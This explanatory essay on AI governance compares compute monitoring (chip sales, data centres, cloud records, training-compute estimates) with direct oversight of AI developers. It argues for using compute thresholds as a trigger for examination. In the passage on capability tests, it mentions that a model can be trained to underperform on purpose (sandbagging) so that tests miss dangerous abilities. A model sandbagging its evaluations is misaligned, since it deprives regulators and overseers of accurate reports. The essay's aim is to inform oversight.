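# Compute monitoring and the oversight of AI developers: trigger or replacement?

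## What compute monitoring and developer oversight each look at

Compute monitoring means observing chips, data centres and cloud services to learn who is using how much computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), and for what. Developer oversight means examining how an AI company tests, secures, uses and releases its models. Governments that want to limit the dangers of the strongest AI models have a reason to begin with compute monitoring, because an outsider can count machines without having to judge a company's conduct, as oversight requires. They then have to decide whether to use monitoring only to identify which companies to examine, or to rely on it instead of examining them.

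These models are very large collections of numbers called parameters. In training, a developer sets the parameters' values by running huge amounts of data through the model on specialised chips. In inference, the developer runs the finished model to answer questions or do work. "Compute" means this computing work, or the chips that do it. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total number of operations, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week. European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, an amount that would take one A100 about a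 thousand years at that rate.

### Why outsiders can watch compute

AI developers run thousands of chips together for weeks or months, which requires a large power supply and cooling plant. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) begins its case for regulating AI through hardware with this physical scale, because nobody can acquire or run tens of thousands of advanced chips inconspicuously. The owner of a chip can also refuse access to it, which is much harder to do with an algorithm or a data set once copies are circulating. Chips also have measurable specifications, which a regulator can add up.

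The supply chain also makes compute easier to monitor, because some of its steps have only one to three firms, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. By comparison, each of the dual-use products that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A step with so few firms is a chokepoint, because watching those firms covers most of the activity. In 2022, AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of high-end chips, so a regulator can monitor them without monitoring products such as games consoles.

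Ownership of AI compute has also become more concentrated. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The underlying data do not capture every owner. However, the companies that own the chips are often not the ones that train models on them.

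### Four places to look

Chip sales are the earliest point at which anyone can observe compute. Manufacturers know who their customers are, but outsiders mostly have to infer it. To estimate who owns chips, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from Nvidia's disclosures that its four or five largest customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue. It then uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them and adjusts the result against the customers' capital spending. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a total produced by this kind of work, measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip.

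Sales data show how many chips were sold and who first bought them, but they become outdated when the chips change hands or move. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route, in which a shell company legally imports chips into a third country, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. One remedy is to have a server at a known location send a signal to the chip, which returns proof of its identity, and to use the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. A US House committee has passed a bill that would require the Commerce Department to introduce location checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

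The second place compute monitoring looks is the data centre. Epoch AI's researchers study satellite images, building permits and company disclosures. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, then use the power and the likely chip types to estimate its compute. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) describes a site in Nebraska with computing capacity equal to about 199,000 H100s, 237 megawatts of power for its computing equipment and a capital cost of $9 billion. Google owns the chips, and the entry lists Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the user but marks this as "speculative".

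Electricity use adds some information about activity, since a large training run draws high power steadily for weeks. But Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation or a financial model. Nobody has published error rates for detecting training this way.

Cloud accounts give an observer more direct information about who is using the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent it from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These providers already record, for billing, how many chips of each type a customer has, for how long, and how the chips are connected. Internet traffic also helps distinguish serving from training, because a cluster that serves customers needs a constant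 connection to them, while a cluster in training mostly reads locally stored data. Automatic classifiers using such signals have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, Ansari reports. The customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and no one has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who are.

Cloud firms can also carry out know-your-customer checks, as banks do, recording who is behind each account and its stated purpose. A provider could track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total nears a legal threshold. Customers can evade this by spreading their work over several providers. Developers that run on their own company's machines, as Google DeepMind does, have no independent cloud provider to monitor them. Monitoring is even less promising for inference. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model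 gains* (2026) doubts that dangerous use of a finished model would take enough compute to stand out to a cloud provider, or that inspecting the content of customers' work on the necessary scale would be legally or commercially viable.

The rest comes from the developer's own reports: the size of the model, the amount of training data, how efficiently the chips ran, and how the company divided its compute between research, training and customers. Outside estimates rely on these disclosures too, so they are less independent than they may appear. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over time in electrical power (0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 1.9 at the end of 2025). Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.25 and 2.19 million H100 equivalents. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know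 how Google divides its chips between the laboratory and its other businesses.

A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip would make some of this inference unnecessary, but no such meter is ready. The H100 has counters that record its operations, but its designers meant them for debugging, and Ansari rates them the weakest option against a dishonest owner. Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

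### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method works from the model. Text enters a language model in small pieces called tokens. For each token the model makes a forward pass, which costs about two operations per parameter, and training adds a backward pass to correct the parameters, which costs about four. Hence:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For a model with 300 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active parameters count. The formula is rough but usable. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose details are public, with 4.06 × 10^25 from a fuller calculation.

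The second method works from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the developer of the same model used 20,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation, for 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds), the total would be about 4.1 x 10^25 FLOP. The two estimates differ by about 15%. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the methods differed by a factor of two at most, so this gap is unremarkable.

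An outsider can observe very little of the first formula. Parameter counts and token counts are trade secrets at most leading companies, and neither can be worked out from a building or a power bill. An outsider can estimate more of the second formula. Satellite images and sales data give a rough number of chips. Data sheets give the peak speed once the chip type is known, and a cloud provider or a power meter can show how long the chips were busy. Only the company knows the utilisation, but for language models it usually lies between 20% and 60%. In the example, that range puts the run between 2.1 x 10^25 and 6.2 x 10^25 FLOP. If the observer also doesn't know whether the developer used a lower-precision number format, which roughly doubles the peak speed, the top of the range rises to about 1.2 x 10^26. The observer could then say with some confidence that the run exceeded 10^25 FLOP, but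 not that it stayed under 10^26.

Even this assumes that all 20,000 chips worked on one model. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its compute about equally between R&D and serving customers in 2025. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Capacity multiplied by time is therefore only an upper limit on the size of a training run. It is an even less precise guide to the compute that counts legally. Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act, a developer must count the compute used to produce private synthetic training data, including discarded samples, but may leave out failed experiments and tests of the model. The same chips may do all of this work in the same week.

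### What developer oversight examines

Developer oversight looks at five main areas. Testing covers what dangerous abilities or faults the company looked for in a model, how hard it looked, and what it did about the results. Security covers how the company protects the model, especially the file of parameters, from theft and tampering. Internal use covers the work the company gives its own models before releasing them to the public, or without ever releasing them. Release decisions cover who may approve a launch, on what evidence, and with what restrictions. Incident handling covers whether staff notice when something goes wrong, whom they tell, and what they change.

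Several of these are already in law. The AI Act obliges developers above its threshold to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, carry out its own evaluations, and require changes or a recall. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An official using these powers reads test reports and questions engineers. The compute figure would help little with that part of the work, because the guidelines let developers omit the compute they spend on evaluations and on red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), so a company that tested its model for months could report the same figure as one that skipped the tests.

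### A threshold is not monitoring

A compute threshold is a rule that gives developers extra duties above a set number of FLOP. Compute monitoring is a way to check which developers have crossed that threshold. A law can set a threshold without monitoring, and the EU's mostly works that way. Developers estimate their own training compute using any method they believe is accurate to within 30%, and document their assumptions. Ansari finds the same reliance on self-reported figures in the 2023 US executive order, which the government revoked in January 2025. Neither regime set up an independent technical means to confirm reported figures or find undeclared training runs.

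European officials could still do some checks with their existing powers. Erben and colleagues suggest that officials ask for both the model-based and hardware-based estimates, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. A developer could make the two agree by falsifying the inputs. Records from cloud providers would be harder to fake, but around three quarters of data centres lie outside Europe, so the EU would need foreign cooperation or a way to enforce its law abroad.

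Monitoring can also exist without a threshold for training compute. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a US export rule of November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing capacity. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports an estimate that this amount equals about 750 H100s. Exporters must keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns each customer. The rule produces a good deal of information about who has access to compute, but it uses that information to control exports and does not require anyone to test a model.

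### Trigger and replacement

In the trigger role, a regulator uses a compute signal only to choose which developers to examine, and bases any conclusions about safety on the examination. Heim and Koessler propose this role for compute, which they call an "initial filter". A model that exceeds a compute threshold such as 10^25 FLOP would undergo capability tests and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the developer must keep. Exceeding the threshold would also trigger a few precautions in the meantime, which the developer could drop if the tests showed they were unnecessary.

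In the replacement role, a regulator relies on compute monitoring instead of examining the developer's practices. If the monitoring finds no forbidden use of the chips, the regulator inquires no further. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, describes an arrangement between states that could work this way. The states gather AI chips into data centres that others can monitor, permit some training runs, such as small runs or runs in narrow, safe fields, and verify that only approved workloads are running. An inspector compares the workload with the approval and need not ask how the company tests or guards its models. The arrangement therefore depends on trust in the monitoring. If that trust fails, the paper's last resort is for states to switch off or disconnect their chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it, which would mean losing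 the economic benefits of inference.

Compute records have also acquired a use outside both roles, as evidence within an audit of the developer, which emerged in 2026.

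## Compute as a trigger: deciding which developers to examine

Apart from a few precautions, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a trigger, because training compute is unusually convenient to measure but only loosely related to danger.

### The two-stage design

The design covers general-purpose models and large-scale harm to society, such as from automated hacking. The compute threshold is the first stage. In the second, the regulator checks whether the model has reached a capability threshold, after the developer has tested it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model needs extra safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A model that stays under every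 capability threshold would need no extra safeguards, however much compute went into it.

Heim and Koessler want the compute stage to show regulators where large-scale risks might be arising and to ensure that companies put enough effort into understanding those risks. A compute threshold can therefore serve its purpose even when the model turns out to be harmless, because nobody knew that before the tests.

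Capability tests measure something closer to what regulators worry about than compute does, but they are harder to use as a first step. A developer can run them only once there is a model to test, and Heim and Koessler consider forecasts of a model's abilities too unreliable to stand in for them. The tests are also expensive, and researchers disagree about how to do them properly. A company can choose tests that suit it, or train a model to underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even a test run in good faith can miss a dangerous ability. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, add that outsiders checking the results need far more access to the model than developers have been willing to give.

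Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two stages, mainly on grounds of cost. It argues that without some threshold, every new model would need a full set of dangerous-capability tests. Developers would run thousands of evaluations on models that foreseeably pose no risk, and many startups could not afford theirs. The article, written in 2024 before OpenAI had released GPT-5, proposed a threshold between the compute used for GPT-4 and the amount expected for GPT-5. Developers would test every model above the threshold, and if they found nothing dangerous, the regulator would raise it.

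### Six features of training compute

Six features of training compute support using it at the first stage. Heim and Koessler consider its correlation with risk the most important of these, and the most open to dispute. Models trained with more compute are generally more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and its failures matter more because more people rely on it.

Training compute is also a single number that the developer can easily calculate. But Pistillo and colleagues point out that the industry has no standard way to measure and report it, and there is disagreement about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main training run, and leave out later fine-tuning, which the EU's AI Act counts. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, though it added 14% in the largest general-purpose case they knew of. They don't think the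 exact method matters much, because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year.

It is hard for a developer to evade a compute threshold without losing performance. If it uses the same methods with less compute, it gets a weaker and less risky model. By contrast, it could lower its score on a known benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without losing much real ability. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which Heim and Koessler class as natural progress, not evasion. That is fair to the developers, but the regulator still misses a model whose compute falls below the threshold.

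Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know before training begins how much compute each will use. A regulator can therefore ask for precautions from the first day. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider can also verify the amount of compute without seeing the model's design or training data.

Sixth, compute tracks cost. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in computing and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100. A threshold that high mostly covers companies that can pay for testing and leaves out startups and academics. This advantage shrinks over time because the compute a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. On that trend, the $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later, and more developers could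 afford to cross the threshold.

Heim and Koessler also rate other measures a regulator might use. The ratings below are their first-pass judgements, not measurements.

| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training | Ease of outside verification | Link with cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High | High |
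| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium | Medium to high |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium | Medium to high |

Compute has the best rating in every column except the link with risk. A regulator can accept this shortcoming when choosing which developers to examine, because the examination comes afterwards, but not when deciding which models are safe.

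### From compute to risk

The link between compute and risk is only "medium" because it is indirect. Training compute correlates with loss, a measure of how far a model's predictions are from the correct answers. Loss correlates with capabilities, and capabilities correlate with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, which is why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

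The link between compute and loss is the most studied. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which loss falls as compute rises. These are patterns in past data, and they might not hold if developers change how they build models.

Capabilities follow loss less smoothly. On a few tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones, though for some of these tasks the trend reversed again with further scaling. On others, ability has seemed to appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues describe tests of addition, subtraction and multiplication in which models did little better than guessing until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to scoring that gives no credit for answers that are almost right. Pistillo and colleagues accept this possibility but think the jumps still matter, because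 an almost right answer is no use to someone who needs the right one.

The risk a model poses depends partly on how many people want to misuse it and how able they are, whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and how well society can cope with an attack or an accident. Two models with the same abilities can therefore pose different risks in different years or places.

Some invented numbers show how quickly a chain like this loses information. Suppose that the correlation between compute and loss is 0.9, between loss and capability 0.8, and between capability and risk 0.7. If the relationships are linear and each quantity affects the next only through the one between them, the correlations multiply:

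0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50

The square of a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. In this example, compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk, even though each link looks fairly strong. That would still be useful for deciding which developers to examine first.

### What compute alone can justify

Heim and Koessler argue that this weakness should limit what a regulator may demand. A crude proxy should trigger only light, provisional duties, and the better the proxy, the more burdensome and final those duties can be. They add that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, so that they reach fewer developers.

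Under this rule, exceeding a compute threshold can oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model, assess its risks and report the findings, all of which produce information. Compute can also justify a few precautions. The main one Heim and Koessler discuss is security against theft of the model. A regulator can't wait for test results before requiring it, because a thief could take the model during training, before there are any results. Heim and Koessler want developers to have a way out of these precautions, and they point to a similar provision in the EU's AI Act, which allows a developer to argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

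They make one exception, for Heim's earlier proposal to use a compute threshold to decide which large cloud providers must check their customers' identities. Under that proposal, the threshold imposes the duty directly, and no later test could lift it. They defend this by arguing that the threshold would be high enough to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies.

### Older rules that work the same way

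Regulators in other fields already use a simple measurement to decide who needs a closer look, and Heim and Koessler cite three cases. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether contaminants exceed a set concentration, and does a more thorough assessment only if they do. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires an impact assessment from organisations that process personal data "on a large scale". It leaves member states to set the threshold, and they have chosen different ones, mostly based on how many people's data an organisation handles.

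In all three cases, exceeding the threshold triggers an assessment but does not determine the result. The cases differ in how close the measured quantity is to the harm. A contaminant's concentration measures the substance that causes the harm, and the figure of 45 million users counts the people a platform could affect. Training compute is further from the harm than either, because it measures an input to a product that may not exist yet.

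That distance is the drawback of getting an early warning. Users can be counted only after a service has attracted them, which would be too late for a model that someone could steal or misuse before its release. The GDPR case also shows that when a law names a measure without fixing a number, similar organisations face different duties in different countries. A threshold stated in FLOP avoids this if regulators also agree on what to count.

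### What the two kinds of error cost

A screen can flag a harmless developer or miss a dangerous one. How serious these errors are depends on what the regulator does with the flag.

Suppose 10 of 200 developers are dangerous, meaning that their models could cause large-scale harm unless the developers add safeguards. A compute threshold flags 15 developers, including 9 of the 10 dangerous ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
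|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 184 | 185 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

This screen catches 90% of the dangerous developers and wrongly flags about 3% of the harmless ones, which is good by the usual standards. But harmless developers are so much more common that 6 of the 15 flags (40%) are false alarms.

If the regulator uses the screen as a trigger, it examines all 15 flagged developers. Assuming the examinations are accurate, it clears the 6 that were flagged by mistake, which lose some time and money. It can then ask each of the other 9 for the safeguards that developer lacks, such as better security at one and more thorough testing at another. The regulator never examines the dangerous developer that the screen missed, and no later step would correct the mistake.

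If the regulator uses the screen as a replacement for examination, it knows only that 15 developers are above the line, so it has to treat them all alike. If it restricts them, the 6 harmless developers stay restricted indefinitely, because they have no examination in which to show that the flag was wrong. Among the 9 dangerous ones, a company with careful testing and strong security faces the same restrictions as a company with neither, and so gains nothing from its care. If the regulator instead lets all 15 go ahead, that includes the 9 dangerous developers. In both cases it misses the tenth dangerous developer, which is below the line.

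The best threshold also depends on whether compute is used as a trigger or a replacement. Suppose that a lower threshold would flag 40 developers, including all 10 dangerous ones, and that 25 of the 40 would be newly flagged, 24 of them harmless and one dangerous. Suppose also that an examination costs $1 million and that restrictions or safeguards cost a developer $50 million. As a trigger, the lower threshold would add 25 examinations and one set of safeguards, for a total of $75 million. As a replacement, it would add 25 sets of restrictions, for a total of $1.25 billion. If the dangerous developer missed by the higher threshold could be expected to do $500 million of harm, the lower threshold would be worthwhile as a trigger but far too expensive as a replacement.

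A false alarm under a trigger usually does much less harm than a miss, so a regulator that intends to examine developers should accept many false alarms, though not an unlimited number, because examiners are scarce. According to Pistillo and colleagues, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2017, and by 2024 over 200 had. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that a line between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, just below the most advanced models of the time, would give a large margin of safety but would be the most likely to burden harmless developers and the officials who check their reports. A line above 10^26 FLOP would focus on the few models most likely to be risky, with some chance of missing others. The Frontier Model Forum worries that a compute threshold could "inundate evaluators" with large models that have only benign abilities.

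### How far others agree

Pistillo and colleagues reach nearly the same position. They describe a compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and say that it should not be an end in itself. They list largely the same advantages of compute as Heim and Koessler, but also stress that no developer can train a model without it.

Pistillo and colleagues go further in two respects. They would allow capability tests to bring a model under regulatory scrutiny even if its compute was below the threshold. Heim and Koessler see some value in combining the two measures, but they hold that an initial filter should use only what is easy to measure early, which for now rules out capability tests. Pistillo and colleagues also suggest that courts and agencies could treat compute as a sign of risk under existing law, even where no threshold applies. In a negligence case, for instance,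 a court might take a very large training run as one indication that the developer should have foreseen harm. Compute would then have some influence on the judgement of the developer's conduct, not just on the choice of whom to examine, although the court would also consider the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the setting of its use.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, rank compute thresholds below both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds set the acceptable likelihood and severity of a harm. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. They think decisions should in principle be based on risk thresholds, but that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this. They therefore recommend that companies use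 risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model, with compute playing no direct part in those decisions.

The Frontier Model Forum agrees less enthusiastically, describing compute thresholds as "at best" an initial filter. It prefers capability thresholds, which it calls an effective compromise and which AI companies already use in their safety frameworks. Companies have an obvious interest in capability thresholds when they choose the thresholds and run the tests themselves. But this preference is compatible with the two-stage design, which also bases decisions about safeguards on capabilities.

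These publications share authors and sources, so their agreement is less independent than it looks. Heim co-wrote the article by Pistillo and colleagues, and Koessler is lead author on the paper about risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum cites Heim and Koessler for the point about an initial filter, as does *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls compute most useful as an "initial" metric, also draws on them. Much of the consensus therefore goes back to one argument. The argument is good, but its evidence consists of scaling laws and Heim and Koessler's own ratings. They give no error rates for compute as a screen, such as those assumed in the invented example.

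### Developers below the line

People may start to treat models below a compute threshold as safe, even though the threshold was meant only to select developers for examination and nobody has found those models to be safe. A developer just under the threshold has no duty to look for dangerous abilities, and it can tell customers and investors that the law does not class its model as a serious risk. Officials with limited time will concentrate on the developers above the threshold.

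California governor Gavin Newsom raised a related doubt in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a state bill that used a compute threshold. He questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations behind a model, or on an evaluation of its actual risks regardless of either. Transformer replied that a regulator cannot know the actual risks without testing, so it needs a way to choose which models to test. The alternatives Transformer considers, such as number of users or demonstrated impact, are less closely related to performance than compute is, and many are known only after release.

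Heim and Koessler reply more directly that most rules for AI should not depend on compute. Bias in hiring or education comes largely from how an organisation uses a model, so rules on bias should apply to that use. Copyright and privacy problems can arise with a model of any size, so the duties that address them should cover every general-purpose model. Tort and criminal law apply to everyone. A developer below the compute threshold would then avoid one set of duties but remain subject to all the others.

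This answers the claim that small developers would go unregulated, but it only partly addresses the worry about catastrophic harm, which is the reason for having the threshold. Rules on hiring or copyright would not lead a developer to discover that its model can help someone make a pathogen. Liability law gives the developer a reason to be careful, but courts act only after the damage is done, and Heim and Koessler themselves argue that irreversible, large-scale harm calls for preventive measures. A small model with a dangerous ability could still reach the public without anyone having been required to test it.

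Another route into regulation could narrow the gap. Transformer notes that some versions of SB 1047 would have covered models with abilities similar to those above the compute line, an approach it calls "a bit of a fudge" but worth accepting. The European Commission can likewise designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less compute than the threshold. But someone has to notice such a model before either rule can apply. A regulator that examines only the developers its compute screen has flagged would have to learn of the model's abilities from the developer's voluntary tests, outside researchers or an incident.

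## Where a compute trigger picks out the wrong developers

A compute trigger misses a dangerous model when the developer reached the dangerous ability with less counted compute than the threshold assumes. This can happen because of better training methods, further training after the main run, using more compute to run the finished model, or counting rules that leave out some of the compute. False alarms occur mostly because developers keep using more compute for training while the threshold stays the same. Misses are harder to correct than false alarms because nobody examines a developer that the trigger has missed.

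### The same ability for less compute

Researchers call the fall in the compute needed for a given ability "algorithmic progress", although better training data contribute to it too. If the required compute falls by a factor g each year, an ability that first took C FLOP will take, t years later:

C / g^t

An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later if g is 3, and about 2.8 × 10^24 if g is 6. The first figure is still just above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The second is little more than a quarter of the threshold, so the threshold would not oblige the developer to test the model.

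Nobody knows g at all precisely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability, because most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation shared the same methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The weak point is k. Two of the Llama generations give a g of 4 or 5, but the third gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50.

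Anson Ho, the paper's lead author, collects other estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gives a personal best guess of 10× per year. The lowest central estimate in that collection is 3×, from a 2024 paper that Ho also led. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach each of several levels of ability has fallen. The median across levels is 16× per year and a weighted average is 60×, but the post's forecast for the coming year is 20×.

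| Estimate | g | Range | Compute after two years for an ability that took 10^26 FLOP | Time until the ability takes 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months |
| MIRI, expectation | 20 | 2 to 200 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |

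The first three rows share an author, so they are not independent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, but that range comes from a 2024 study, so it leaves out the higher recent estimates.

Small developers may not benefit from some of the measured progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, of a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, only about 2.6-fold was independent of scale. If that is right, the capability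 a developer can reach without crossing a fixed threshold grows slowly for one with a tiny budget and faster for a well-funded company just below the threshold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the results for larger runs are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute accounted for 80% to 90% of the performance of the best-scoring models, so a compute trigger should pick out the leading developers fairly reliably.

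Below the frontier, the link between compute and performance is much weaker. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold over the period, and with smaller developers included it fell almost 8,000-fold. Efficiency also varies within a single company, where models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th, after allowing for release date. With that gap, a company could get the same score from a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP and one trained with 1.2 × 10^26, but a threshold of 10^25 would bring only the second to the regulator's attention.

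### Larger budgets and more false alarms

Each ability takes less compute to reach over time, but the largest developers keep using more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have exceeded 10^26, with the number added rising each year. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold within months.

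How many of these would be false alarms depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the fiftieth model with that ability is as dangerous as the first unless society has built defences in the meantime. If it comes mainly from new abilities that nobody has studied, most models that have just passed an old threshold add little danger. Either way, the regulator has more developers to examine and may examine each one less thoroughly.

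### Training after the main run

In 2024, Heim and Koessler could treat fine-tuning as a small addition to pre-training. Since then, developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. They use it to build reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering.

OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because the company concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier. A regulator ranking the two by compute would have put the weaker model first. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-5, so the reversal may have been temporary. Epoch AI also estimates that the gain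 from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly ten times as much compute, but only on certain science and mathematics tests.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around pre-training would miss abilities gained after it. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, a term Caputo thought would have to be stretched quite far to cover reasoning models. Counting post-training compute closes part of the gap. But if a unit of compute adds more ability in post-training than in pre-training, a model can still be more capable than its total training compute suggests.

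Developers can also transfer ability from a large model to a small one through distillation, in which they train the small "student" model on the outputs of the large "teacher". Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities and used 3% of the teacher's training compute. Distillation can spread an existing ability to models trained with less compute, but it doesn't extend what the best models can do. If the regulator knows that the student exists and has already examined the teacher, it has some idea of what to look for in the student.

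### Compute spent after training

*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses "non-model gains" to mean improvements that come from outside the model. The largest may be inference gain, the extra ability a user gets by letting a model think for longer or try many times. One such technique let Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.

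A model that small could hardly come to the regulator's attention through ordinary training. At six operations per parameter per token, it would need about 420 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Caputo cites an estimate that the world's stock of text is about 300 trillion tokens.

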